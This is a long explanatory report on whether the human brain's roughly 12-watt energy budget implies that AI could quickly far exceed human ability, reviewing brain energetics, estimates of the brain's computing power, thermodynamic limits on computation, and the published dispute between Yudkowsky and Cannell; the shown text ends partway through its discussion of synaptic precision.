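# Does the human brain's small energy budget show that AI can go far beyond human ability?

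## The argument and the figures it starts from

The human brain runs on about 12 watts of power, roughly what an LED light bulb draws. Several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), most prominently Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treat such modest hardware as a sign that other minds could far exceed human ability. A brain has to run on food and fit inside a skull, while a computer can be larger and use as much electricity as its owners are willing to pay for. Some of these writers also argue that faster thinking may be all that is needed to produce inventions that physics permits but nobody has managed to make. Their usual example is molecular nanotechnology, the engineer K. Eric Drexler's proposal for machines that build products by placing atoms or molecules exactly where a design requires.

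The answer matters mostly because it affects how much time people would have to prepare. If AI can easily gain much more ability, it could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or months (a "fast takeoff"), leaving little time to notice and fix mistakes. If those gains require decades of building factories and doing laboratory work, people would have more time.

The argument has no settled name ("the 12-watt argument" will do), and its supporters rarely write it out in full. Step by step it goes like this:

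1. Human thought runs on about 12 watts.
2. Biology and evolution set that budget, and it is not the most a mind can use.
3. Some possible technologies, nanotechnology above all, are missing because humans think slowly.
4. AI escapes these limits.

Therefore a large capability overhang exists.

A capability overhang is ability or technology that existing resources and knowledge already permit but that nobody has yet realised, so that it could arrive quickly. It is easy to confuse with headroom, which is the distance between human cognitive ability and the best that physics and engineering allow. The headroom above human calculation was enormous in 1900, since physics permitted a microchip then just as it does now. But there was no overhang to speak of, because nobody had the theory, the materials or the factories. A useful program that would run on today's phones, and that nobody has thought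 to write, is overhang. (Writers on AI also speak of a hardware overhang, the case in which enough computers already exist to run very many capable AIs as soon as someone finds the right methods.)

Premises 1 and 2, if true, show only that there is headroom. Showing that there is an overhang also requires premises 3 and 4, and it requires that the chips, power stations and laboratories for the job already exist or that AI could get them quickly. The four premises don't include this last assumption.

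### Twelve watts, or ten, or twenty

The 12-watt figure comes from a calculation in Scientific American's *Does Thinking Really Hard Burn More Calories?* It starts from the resting metabolic rate, the energy a body uses in a day at rest, and takes 1,300 kilocalories as the average. That is about 54 kilocalories an hour, or 63 watts. The brain makes up only 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of its resting energy, which is 12.6 watts. This is rounded down in the article to "around 12".

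The result depends on the person's resting rate. For someone with a resting rate of 1,800 kilocalories a day, the same steps give 17 watts for the brain. The familiar figure of 20 watts results if the body uses 2,000 kilocalories a day, which is close to 100 watts, and the brain again takes a fifth. That figure is probably a little high, because the 20 percent share applies to the resting rate, and 2,000 kilocalories is closer to the intake for a whole day that includes some movement.

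The science writer Carl Zimmer (2006), in *You're a Dim Bulb*, found the ten-watt figure in a press release about the Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen and traced it back to the poet Paul Valéry. Zimmer asked Bill Leonard, who studies human brain evolution at Northwestern University, whether it was true, and Leonard said it was close but a bit low. Ten watts is 207 kilocalories a day, enough for a brain of about 1,000 grams, at the bottom of the modern human range. An average brain of 1,300 to 1,400 grams needs 250 to 300 kilocalories a day, which Leonard put at up to about 15 watts. The lower figure, 250 kilocalories a day, is 12.1 watts.

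Some people use "10 watts" to mean only part of the brain's power. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle took a total of 25 watts from a neuroscience textbook and cut it to 10 because a good part of the energy does no useful computing. Boahen and Valéry use 10 watts to mean the brain's total power.

From here on, this report takes the brain's power budget to be 12 watts, with 20 watts as the alternative. A machine that draws 12 kilowatts has 1,000 times the brain's budget if the brain uses 12 watts and 600 times if it uses 20, a difference too small to change any conclusion about superhuman AI.

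### Watts, joules and FLOP

A watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. At 12 watts, a brain uses about a million joules a day and about 3,150 kilowatt-hours over thirty years. An average American home uses that much in under four months.

The difference matters because a machine can outdo a brain either by drawing more power or by getting more thinking out of each joule. Premise 2 is about the first. Much of the disagreement over the argument arises because some people defend one while others attack the other, and both sides believe they are discussing the same thing.

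Most of the comparisons involve gaps so wide that writers measure them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Watson, the IBM system that beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, ran on ninety servers that each used around 1,000 watts, according to Scientific American. The total of 90 kilowatts would run 7,500 brains at 12 watts each, a gap of nearly four orders of magnitude. Zimmer also reports Boahen's comparison, in which a computer as powerful as the brain would need a gigawatt, eight orders of magnitude above 10 watts. Both figures describe old machines, but they are a reminder that silicon has often used far more power than biology for the same work, so a machine that uses a thousand times the brain's power won't necessarily do a thousand times as much thinking.

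Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs each second. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, estimates that a human brain uses between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty years of growing up and learning. Thirty years is a little under a billion seconds, so this is about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

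The top of that range is a hundred times the bottom, and the range is only one person's estimate. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, tried four methods of estimating this computing power and warned that neuroscientists understand too little about how the brain processes information for any of them to be robust. The argument therefore starts from the brain's energy use, which biologists know to within a factor of two, but soon depends on the computing power needed to match the brain, which nobody knows to within a factor of a hundred.

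### From Merkle's essay to Yudkowsky and Soares

Merkle's essay, first published in the nanotechnology newsletter *Foresight Update*, is an early source for much of this. He used three methods to estimate how many basic operations a brain can perform per second.

Merkle's first estimate multiplied the number of synapses by the rate at which they handle impulses. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections where one neuron passes signals to another, and each handles about ten impulses a second. If processing one impulse at one synapse counts as a synaptic operation, the brain performs about 10¹⁶ of them a second. His second estimate scaled up from the retina, whose workings are better understood. He allowed 100 additions for each computation and 100 computations a second for each of the million fibres in the optic nerve, which gives 10¹⁰ additions a second. The brain has between 100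 and 10,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina, so it should perform 10¹² to 10¹⁴ additions a second.

The essay takes its title from the remaining estimate. In an insulated nerve fibre, an impulse jumps from one gap in the insulation to the next, about a millimetre away. Each jump discharges a stretch of cell membrane, which the cell must then recharge, like a capacitor. Merkle put the capacitance of one stretch, C, at 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and the voltage, V, at 0.11 volts. The energy per jump is then ½CV², or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Ten watts can therefore power at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second across the whole brain, and 20 watts at most 4 × 10¹⁵.

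To turn jumps into synaptic operations, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses. His textbooks did not give it, so he inferred it. A person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds, which is enough time for at most 100 synapses at a millisecond each. The signal travels perhaps 100 millimetres in that time, so he assumed one synapse per millimetre, and therefore one synaptic operation per jump. The method is rough, but Merkle meant the result as a ceiling and thought it unlikely to be out by more than an order of magnitude. He settled on a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations a second.

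He then compared this with a desktop computer of the kind he expected from mature nanotechnology. It would perform 10²⁵ gate operations a second, a gate being the basic switching element of a logic circuit, and with the right software it would match a billion to a trillion human beings. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts one gate operation as equal to one synaptic operation, and a gate operation does much less. If a synaptic operation takes a thousand gate operations, the machine matches a million to a billion people, which barely weakens the argument.

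Merkle also said that a personal computer would one day solve alone any problem that all of humanity could solve by dropping everything else and thinking about it together. This is close to premise 3. But in his essay, nanotechnology supplies the computers that make superhuman thinking possible. Later writers mostly reverse this order, with AI developing the nanotechnology. Anyone who combines the two claims has to say which computers the AI would first run on, and those must be computers that can be built without nanotechnology.

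By late 2021 Yudkowsky was arguing that the brain wastes energy. In a passage quoted by Cannell, a programmer who writes about neuroscience and deep learning, he put the brain's computation at something like half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. The limit usually used for such comparisons is the Landauer limit, the least heat that physics requires when a computer erases one bit. Cannell replied in April 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. He thought that Yudkowsky had the physics badly wrong and that the brain is close to as energy-efficient as an ordinary computer can be.

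On 24 April, the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil (2023) replied to Cannell on the site with *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, objecting that Cannell had presented limits of present engineering as limits of physics. Another member found this unpersuasive because Cannell had written only about conventional machines. Two days later, in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, that member offered money for a proper check of Cannell's work.

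The 12-watt version of the argument appears in a reader's comment beneath DaemonicSigil's post. The reader found the dispute about efficiency slightly beside the point. Even if the brain is perfectly efficient, the reader argued, its energy use reflects the calories that human ancestors could find, and its size reflects the largest head that a woman can safely give birth to. A superintelligence therefore "need only provide more than the brain’s 12 watts of power" to perform more computations than physics allows a brain. The arithmetic is hard to fault because, if each operation takes a fixed amount of energy, doubling the power doubles the number of operations per second, however close that amount already is to the physical limit.

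The same comment is much less help with the rest of the argument. Its author had no idea how many operations an ideal reasoner would need, and thought the biggest uncertainty by far was how an agent's amount of computation relates to its ability to influence the world, which is the relationship premise 3 depends on.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares supplied the link in 2025, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using speed instead of watts. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) estimate that AIs could think at least 10,000 times faster than people on existing hardware. In a companion page, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they refer readers who wonder how long nanotechnology would take to invent back to that figure. They concede that an AI would need some time for physical experiments, but doubt that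 this would hinder a superintelligence much. Because they start from the chips of 2025, they avoid the problem of needing nanotechnology to develop nanotechnology.

### Which premise the critics reject

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Cannell and others dispute premise 2, denying that evolution left much waste for a better design to remove. In *Brain Efficiency*, he estimates that the energy used by the brain's wiring is within about a factor of ten of the minimum needed to send signals.

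Sceptics about nanotechnology reject premise 3 because, as Cannell argues, living cells already rearrange matter using nearly the least energy possible, and no intelligence can improve much on that. Other opponents grant that the technology is possible, but think the need for experiments, equipment and money holds it back more than slow thinking does.

People who study the supply of computing hardware tend to reject premise 4, arguing that an AI avoids the limits of the skull but is limited instead by chip factories, which take years to expand. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the step to the conclusion. In a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8* quotes, he objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

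Cannell sides with the critics more than once here, but he does not think AI will stall at the human level. In his replies to DaemonicSigil, he expects fast but mostly smooth progress towards a technological singularity in about 2048, and says raw speed is probably the largest single effect of digital minds. He disputes that a machine could reach that point overnight by rewriting its own code on the hardware it already has.

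## What the brain's energy pays for, and why evolution kept the budget small

Premise 2 is that biology and evolution set the brain's 12-watt budget, and that a mind could make use of more. Testing either claim requires knowing what the brain uses its energy for.

### From glucose to ion pumps

Nearly all of the brain's energy comes from glucose, a sugar that the blood delivers. Cells burn each glucose molecule with oxygen and use the energy to make 30 to 32 molecules of adenosine triphosphate (ATP), which carries energy to wherever a cell needs it. A large part of that ATP drives pumps in the membranes of neurons. At rest, a neuron keeps sodium ions outside and potassium ions inside, and this imbalance stores energy like a charged battery. When the neuron receives or sends a signal, channels in the membrane open, sodium flows in and potassium flows out. Most of the energy used for a signal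 goes to the pumps, which then restore the imbalance, using one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions they push back out.

The brain stores very little energy, so it needs a constant supply. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, reports that people lose consciousness about 15 seconds after cardiac arrest.

*The metabolic costs of cognition*, an overview by Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), puts the brain's total power at about 17 watts. In grey matter, which holds the cell bodies of neurons and most of the synapses, about 70 percent of the energy goes to signalling. Transmission at synapses takes 49 percent, and the electrical impulses that travel along nerve fibres ("spikes") take 9 percent. In white matter, which is mostly the insulated fibres that link distant regions, signalling takes only 18 percent. The rest keeps the cells charged and in repair.

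Biologists are still revising these shares. An older budget for rodents attributed almost half of the energy used in grey matter to spikes. More recent measurements, reviewed in *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, show that the sodium entering during a spike is only 25 percent above the theoretical minimum, so spikes use a good deal less energy than the older budget estimated. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* puts upkeep at around 45 percent of the brain's baseline energy, a larger share than in many budgets, and adds that the processes using it are poorly understood.

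Hard thinking barely changes the brain's total energy use. Jamadar and colleagues conclude that demanding, goal-directed tasks raise the brain's glucose use by about 5 percent over rest, or 0.6 watts on a 12-watt budget. Thinking uses more than this extra 0.6 watts, because a person lying idle in a scanner is still storing memories, daydreaming and regulating a body. The constant background activity also seems to let the brain respond quickly. A brain that fell nearly silent between tasks would save energy, but Jamadar and colleagues expect that it would be slow to start the next one.

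Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided energy use by purpose. They counted spikes and the release of transmitter chemicals as communication, and counted as computation roughly the work a neuron does in adding up its inputs until it fires. A preprint of the same analysis, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. These figures are for energy supplied as ATP, and the brain takes in more than that as glucose because some energy is lost as heat when cells make ATP. The ratio depends on details of the accounting. In an earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert (2020) had put computation at 0.2 watts and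 the ratio at a little over 20.

Thinking uses the 3.5 watts for communication as well as the tenth of a watt for computation, because a neuron that adds up its inputs and passes nothing on contributes nothing to a thought. A mind with 12 watts for computation alone would therefore not have a hundred times more energy for thought. The line between computation and communication is also partly a matter of definition. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* attributes four fifths of the cortex's energy use to communication, a much less lopsided split. By either estimate, the brain uses several times as much energy to move signals around as to combine them.

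### Very few neurons at once

Signals take so much energy that the brain can send only a few of them. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) calculated from measurements of glucose use that the human cortex makes about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute and that ion pumps use half of them. Of that half, 1.3 × 10²¹ keep neurons and their supporting cells charged at rest, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ a minute to reverse the ion flows that spikes cause. Each spike needs about 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP molecules for this, so the cortex's roughly 19 billion neurons can average only 0.16 spikes per second each, or one spike every six seconds.

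Neurons busy with a task fire far faster than this, at up to 100 spikes a second in monkeys. If a strong signal is ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, the energy budget allows only 1 in 312 neurons to produce one at any moment, and only if all the others stay silent. When Lennie instead used assumptions that all lowered the energy needed per spike, the average rose to 0.94 spikes a second. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) puts the ceiling at 3.1 spikes per second per neuron, above which the brain would need more energy than it normally uses.

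Other sources give higher average firing rates. A calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, which the same work reports, assumes that 100 billion neurons each fire once a second and use 10⁻¹⁰ joules per spike, for a total of 10 watts. It adds another 10 watts for 10¹⁵ synapses that each receive one signal a second at 10⁻¹⁴ joules. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* reports an average of four spikes a second. Part of the gap may arise because experimenters using electrodes easily find active neurons and miss quiet ones, as Lennie points out. The gap would narrow further if each spike used less energy. But even at four spikes a second, most of the cortex is quiet most of the time.

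The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey told Quanta Magazine that neurons fire at low rates because doing so is energy-efficient. A neuron would send the most information per second at around 250 spikes a second, but it sends the most information per ATP molecule at under 10. Many signals also fail at the synapse, where a spike triggers transmitter release only about 20 percent of the time. These features would make sense if the brain evolved to run on little food rather than to process as much information as possible.

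There is some direct evidence that more energy lets the brain represent information more precisely, at least when energy is scarce. *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* describes how the cortex of underfed mice represents visual information less precisely and so uses less energy.

However, the space and energy a neuron needs rise steeply with its firing rate. According to *Why a Bigger Brain?*, a textbook chapter on the design of nervous systems, the axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, has to widen in proportion to the firing rate, so its volume grows as the square of the rate. Doubling the firing rate takes four times the space and energy. If that rule held all the way from 4 spikes a second to 250, the axons would need nearly 4,000 times their present volume. The second half of premise 2 is correct that neurons could use more energy, but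 each extra unit of energy would raise the firing rate by less than the one before.

### How much computing the budget buys

Merkle estimated 10¹⁶ synaptic operations a second by assuming ten impulses a second at each synapse. If the whole brain fires as sparsely as Lennie estimated for the cortex, the figure falls to 1.6 × 10¹⁴. Converting synaptic operations to FLOP adds more uncertainty, because nobody knows how much arithmetic it takes to reproduce what one synapse does.

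The most thorough attempt is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to forecast when AI systems would match people at various tasks.

He most trusts what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. It gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. For example, if 10¹⁵ synapses each handle one signal a second and each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model, the total is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Fewer synapses or lower firing rates, both of which are plausible, would lower the bottom of the range to 10¹³ FLOP/s.

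The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up the computation required to the whole brain. Merkle's retina estimate was an early example. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and partly because it is unclear what the visual cortex is doing. He also derives an upper bound from the brain's energy budget and Landauer's principle. He briefly mentions another method, based on the amount of communication in the brain, but had not vetted it.

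Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at less than 10 percent. Cannell's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ is in the middle of the mechanistic range.

These methods estimate how much computing would be enough, but a cleverer design than the brain's might need much less. The estimates also assume the right software, which may be very hard to create, and enough memory to keep the processors busy. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the strengths of all the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith adds that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low estimates.

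Dividing the mechanistic range by 12 watts gives about 10¹² to 10¹⁶ FLOP per joule. Any claim that a machine is more or less efficient than the brain is subject to that uncertainty. In 2020, a V100 graphics processor, which cost about $10,000, performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷. If operations per second were all that mattered, a machine that matched the human mind would probably have existed by then.

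### What kept the budget small

Food is the obvious limit. Neurons seem to cost much the same from one species to another. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* puts the cost of the cerebral cortex at 15.6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, which comes to 86 kilocalories for an orangutan and 249 for a human. (The human figure is 12 watts for the cortex alone, so it fits a 20-watt brain better than a 12-watt one.)

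The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that other apes don't have enough time in the day to eat for a larger brain. Their brains use about 9 percent of their energy, and they already forage for up to eight hours a day to feed their brains and large bodies. She told Scientific American that humans could support 86 billion neurons only because cooking gets more calories out of the same food. She places the start of cooking about 1.5 million years ago, around when brains began to grow quickly.

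Archaeologists dispute that date, because common traces of hearths are only about 400,000 years old. *The uniqueness of the human brain* points to another explanation, that humans have a faster metabolism than the great apes, which may have favoured a larger brain. The two explanations are compatible, and in both, the energy supply limited brain size. People with plenty of food no longer face that limit. A second human cortex would need 249 kilocalories a day, about as much as a chocolate bar provides.

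The reader whose comment is behind the 12-watt version of the argument also relied on the size of a newborn's head. In the traditional account, evolution had to compromise between a pelvis narrow enough for walking upright and one wide enough to deliver a big-brained baby. The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and colleagues challenged this in 2012, arguing that a somewhat wider pelvis would not make walking much harder, and that birth comes when the fetus is about to need more energy than the mother's metabolism can supply. If they are right, the limit on a newborn's head size is largely an energy limit as well. Either way, a human brain does most of its growing after birth, so a larger adult brain doesn't strictly require a larger head at birth.

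It would, however, increase the energy a child needs. A young child's brain takes up to half of the energy the body uses at rest, according to Jamadar and colleagues, and Scientific American puts the share at 65 percent in newborns. The reason seems to be the number of synapses. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (2014) reports that the energy each synapse uses in a given region of the cortex stays nearly constant from birth to adulthood, at around 7,000 glucose molecules a second in humans. A child's brain therefore needs more energy as it forms more synapses. How much this need limited our ancestors depends on how much food parents and other relatives could bring home. Slow growth may also have had a benefit, since a long childhood leaves more time to learn.

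Signal delay also limits the brain, and more food doesn't remove that limit. In a bigger brain, signals have farther to travel. Thicker axons carry them faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and increases the speed by only about 40 percent. The wiring, or white matter, also takes up a larger share of the space in bigger brains. Research cited in Werbos and Wack's *Beyond scaling* (2026) found that, across 59 mammal species, white matter volume grows as the 1.23 power of grey matter volume, so a brain with twice the grey matter has about 2.3 times the white matter. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* concludes that brains probably give up some computing power to limit their size and energy use.

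Smaller neurons packed closer together would shorten the distances. But the channels that let ions through the membrane open at random, and a very thin axon has so few of them that one accidental opening can set off a spike. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to be useful at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain are close to that size and probably produce about six false spikes a second.

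This doesn't prove that the human brain is as large as a useful brain can be. Primates partly avoid the wiring problem because most of their neurons stay small as the brain grows. A rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to hold the 86 billion neurons that fit in a 1.4-kilogram human brain. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit and expects diminishing returns.

Heat is the weakest of the proposed limits. The anthropologist Dean Falk suggested in 1990 that human brains could grow only once the veins of the head could cool them well enough. A rough calculation makes this hard to believe, at least for a person at rest. The heart pumps about 6 litres of blood a minute, and 16 percent of that, roughly 1 litre, goes to the brain. The brain's 12 to 20 watts of heat warm that blood by 0.2 to 0.3 degrees Celsius. A brain that used twice the power with the same blood flow would warm it by about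 half a degree. Cooling could matter more for someone running in the midday sun, whose muscles produce far more heat than the brain.

So the first half of premise 2 is mostly right. Food, pregnancy and childhood limited how much energy our ancestors' brains could use, and computers face none of these limits. Delay and noise also affect computers, but the figures here are specific to axons and ion channels.

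### Would more energy have bought more intelligence?

The second half of the premise is harder to test, because nobody can give a person a 24-watt brain. But brain size varies between people, and larger brains use more energy. In 2015 the psychologist Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of brain volume and intelligence test scores, covering more than 8,000 people. The correlation was 0.24, so differences in volume account for about 6 percent of the differences in scores. On average, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than the mean (roughly a tenth larger, and perhaps using a watt more) would score 3.6 IQ points higher. Even that small effect may not come from the extra tissue, since childhood nutrition, for example, could affect both brain size and scores.

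Scores have changed much more than this while the brain kept running on the same 12 watts. Werbos and Wack note that IQ scores rose by about 30 points over the twentieth century, although brains did not change biologically. Better schooling and more practice with tests probably explain much of the rise, so people's underlying ability may not have grown as much, but they still became much better at whatever the tests measure.

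Brain size and intelligence are even more loosely linked across species. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter. Elephants have far larger brains than humans, but 97 percent of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. An elephant's neurons are also bigger and farther apart than a human's. Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist in Bremen, told Scientific American that across species, intelligence correlates only with the number of neurons in the cortex and how fast they work.

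Whales are a problem even for that rule. The neocortex of a pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons, against 16 billion in the human cortex. If whale neurons use as much energy as primate neurons, which is far from certain, the whale's cortex uses about 28 watts, more than twice as much as a human's. Pilot whales have not built anything, but animals without hands that live in water would struggle to build things however clever they were, and nobody has a good way to test a whale's reasoning. The comparison shows that a cortex with more neurons, and probably more power, is not enough to produce science or technology, though it can't show that whales are less intelligent than people in every respect.

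Comparisons between people are more informative, because their brains are so similar. Albert Einstein's brain weighed 1,230 grams at his death, slightly less than average. At the energy use per gram that Leonard gave, it would have run on about 12 watts, or perhaps a little more in 1905, because brains shrink with age and he died at 76. Einstein is only one case, but nobody has found that outstanding mathematicians or physicists use two or three times the usual power, and the body could hardly supply it. Some evidence even points the other way. In 1988 the psychologist Richard Haier and colleagues scanned the brains of eight volunteers as they worked on a hard reasoning test, and those who did best used less glucose. The sample was very small, though, and later studies have had mixed results.

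If exceptional people don't differ from everyone else in how much power their brains use, they may differ partly in how their brains are laid out. In 2014 Emiliano Santarnecchi of Harvard Medical School found that people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. Edward Bullmore of Cambridge and his collaborators had found something similar for working memory in 2009, in 29 people. Direct long-distance connections are among the parts of the brain that need more energy, so some energy seems to go towards intelligence. Bullmore concluded that a brain can't simply minimise its wiring. But the differences in energy are small changes within a nearly fixed budget, and what people have learned also matters.

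Dividing a machine's power by 12 watts therefore does not measure how much more intelligent it is than a person. Energy limits what brains can do, and they would probably have evolved differently if food had been plentiful. But if an ordinary person and Einstein both ran on about 12 watts, a better-organised mind might outdo people without using more power. The 12-watt argument's emphasis on power can make this possibility easy to miss.

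## How close the brain is to the physical limits of computing

If a better-organised mind could outdo people on the same 12 watts, it matters how close the brain already comes to the most computing that physics allows per joule. Cannell explains in *Brain Efficiency* that if the brain is a million times less efficient than the best computers engineers can hope to build, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after they match it, and AI might make those improvements much faster. If the brain is already close to the best achievable efficiency, a chip that matches it has little room left to improve.

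Estimates of how far the brain is from the physical limits of computing range from a factor of about ten to a factor of several million. Much of this spread arises because people compared the brain with different limits.

### The price of erasing a bit

The best-known limit concerns the heat computers give off when they erase information. It grew out of a nineteenth-century puzzle by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who imagined a tiny demon that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, heating one side of a box and cooling the other without any work. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this, so the demon must use energy somewhere. In the 1920s Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single particle and a yes-or-no decision, and argued that the demon uses the energy when it makes measurements, which was wrong according to Communications of the ACM. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM,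 argued that erasing information has to give off heat. His colleague Charles Bennett later used this to explain the demon, which must eventually erase its memory.

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. Two possible states become one, so the bit's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which at absolute temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat. *Landauer's Principle* (2016), an online notebook entry, calls this result "somewhat disputed", and philosophers of physics still argue about how general the proof is. But in 2012 physicists erased a bit stored in the position of a glass bead in water, and the heat released fell towards kT ln 2 the more slowly they erased it.

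Many steps of a calculation can be done without erasing information. If a computer replaces 5 and 7 with their sum, 12, it loses information, because 12 could also have come from 4 and 8. If it keeps the 5 beside the 12, it can run the step backwards to recover the 7. Engineers call a machine that works this way reversible. Ordinary computers are irreversible because they constantly discard bits, and the brain is irreversible too.

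Erasing one bit at body temperature, 310 kelvin, takes at least kT ln 2, or 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Most people in this dispute use a more convenient unit, the electronvolt (eV), which is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. In that unit, the minimum is 0.0185 eV. The brain's 12 watts is enough for about 4 × 10²¹ erasures a second at that minimum. The brain performs something like 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second, so it has enough energy for 4 million to 40 million erasures per operation.

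Lennie's figures for the cortex lead to a similar result. One ATP molecule supplies about 0.5 eV, enough for 27 erasures, and each spike uses about 2.2 billion ATP molecules. If the spike reaches 10,000 synapses, that is enough energy for about 6 million erasures per synapse.

How close the brain is to the limit therefore depends on how many erasures one synaptic operation needs. A synapse scales an incoming signal by its own strength, so people usually compare the operation to multiplying two 8-bit numbers (whole numbers from 0 to 255). Here are four ways to estimate the energy that multiplication needs, and how far above each estimate the brain would be if all 12 watts went into synaptic operations.

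| What one operation needs | Least energy | Brain's excess at 10¹⁵ operations a second | Brain's excess at 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One erasure | 0.0185 eV | 4 million times | 40 million times |
| 16 erasures, one for each bit of the two inputs | 0.3 eV | 250,000 times | 2.5 million times |
| 300 erasures, one for each logic gate in a simple multiplier | 5.6 eV | 13,000 times | 130,000 times |
| An analog multiplication using tens of thousands of moving charges | 6,000 eV | 12 times | 120 times |

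Some of the 12 watts goes to upkeep, so the true gaps are smaller, probably by less than a factor of two or three. This correction is minor compared with the difference between the rows.

### Half a million times above the limit

In his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky estimated that the brain uses roughly half a million times more energy to compute than thermodynamics requires at body temperature, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions across each stretch of membrane before they can fire again. He argued that a mind as capable as a human one could run on less computing than a brain uses, partly because biology is not very efficient, especially at complicated things it started doing recently. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's ATP, may be close to 100 percent efficient, but it is over 1.5 billion years old and all of metabolism depends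 on it.

He didn't show how he got this number. By the arithmetic above, it is correct if a synaptic operation needs between 8 and 80 erasures. That range is plausible for multiplication alone, which needs at most 16 erasures, but too low if a synapse does much else.

Yudkowsky then took the wastefulness of neurons as a sign that the mind's software is wasteful too, and put its efficiency at below 1 percent of the best possible. The ion pumps are poor evidence for this claim, though it may be true. Evolution can't easily replace the way every nerve cell in every animal carries a signal, but it could still have produced good ways to learn and reason with neurons that waste energy.

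### Cannell's case for a factor of ten

Cannell published his estimate in 2022, before the argument with Yudkowsky became heated. He thinks kT ln 2 is far too low an energy estimate for any ordinary computer, and he adds three other energy requirements to it.

One reason ordinary computers use more energy than the Landauer limit is that their bits must be reliable. An energy barrier separates a 0 from a 1, and heat can push a bit across it. The chance of this for a barrier of height E is about e^(−E/kT). At room temperature, a barrier of 0.1 eV lets through about one error in fifty. A barrier of 1 eV lets through about two in 10¹⁷, which is closer to the error rate needed in a chip with billions of transistors that each switch about a billion times a second. An ordinary chip also loses all of a bit's energy as heat each time the bit switches. By this reasoning, switching a reliable bit takes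 around 1 eV, more than 50 times the Landauer limit.

Multiplying numbers in a synapse also takes energy. Unlike a digital multiplier, which works on separate bits, a synapse is analog and represents a number by the size of a current. The current consists of individual charged particles that arrive at random, so with N particles it fluctuates by about 1/√N of its total. Telling 256 levels apart requires a fluctuation of about 1/256, so N has to be about 256², or 65,000. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000. At 0.1 eV each, which corresponds roughly to the voltage neurons use, 65,000 charges come to roughly 6,000 eV. He estimates that all the brain's synapses together need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

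The assumption of 8 bits matters a great deal because each extra bit of precision quadruples the number of charges needed. Cannell cites measurements from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, that put the average precision of a synapse at around 5 bits, which would need only about 1,000 charges, or 100 eV. He answers that synapses vary, and that the few very precise ones account for most of the energy used. That could well be true, but the estimate then depends on how many precise synapses there are.

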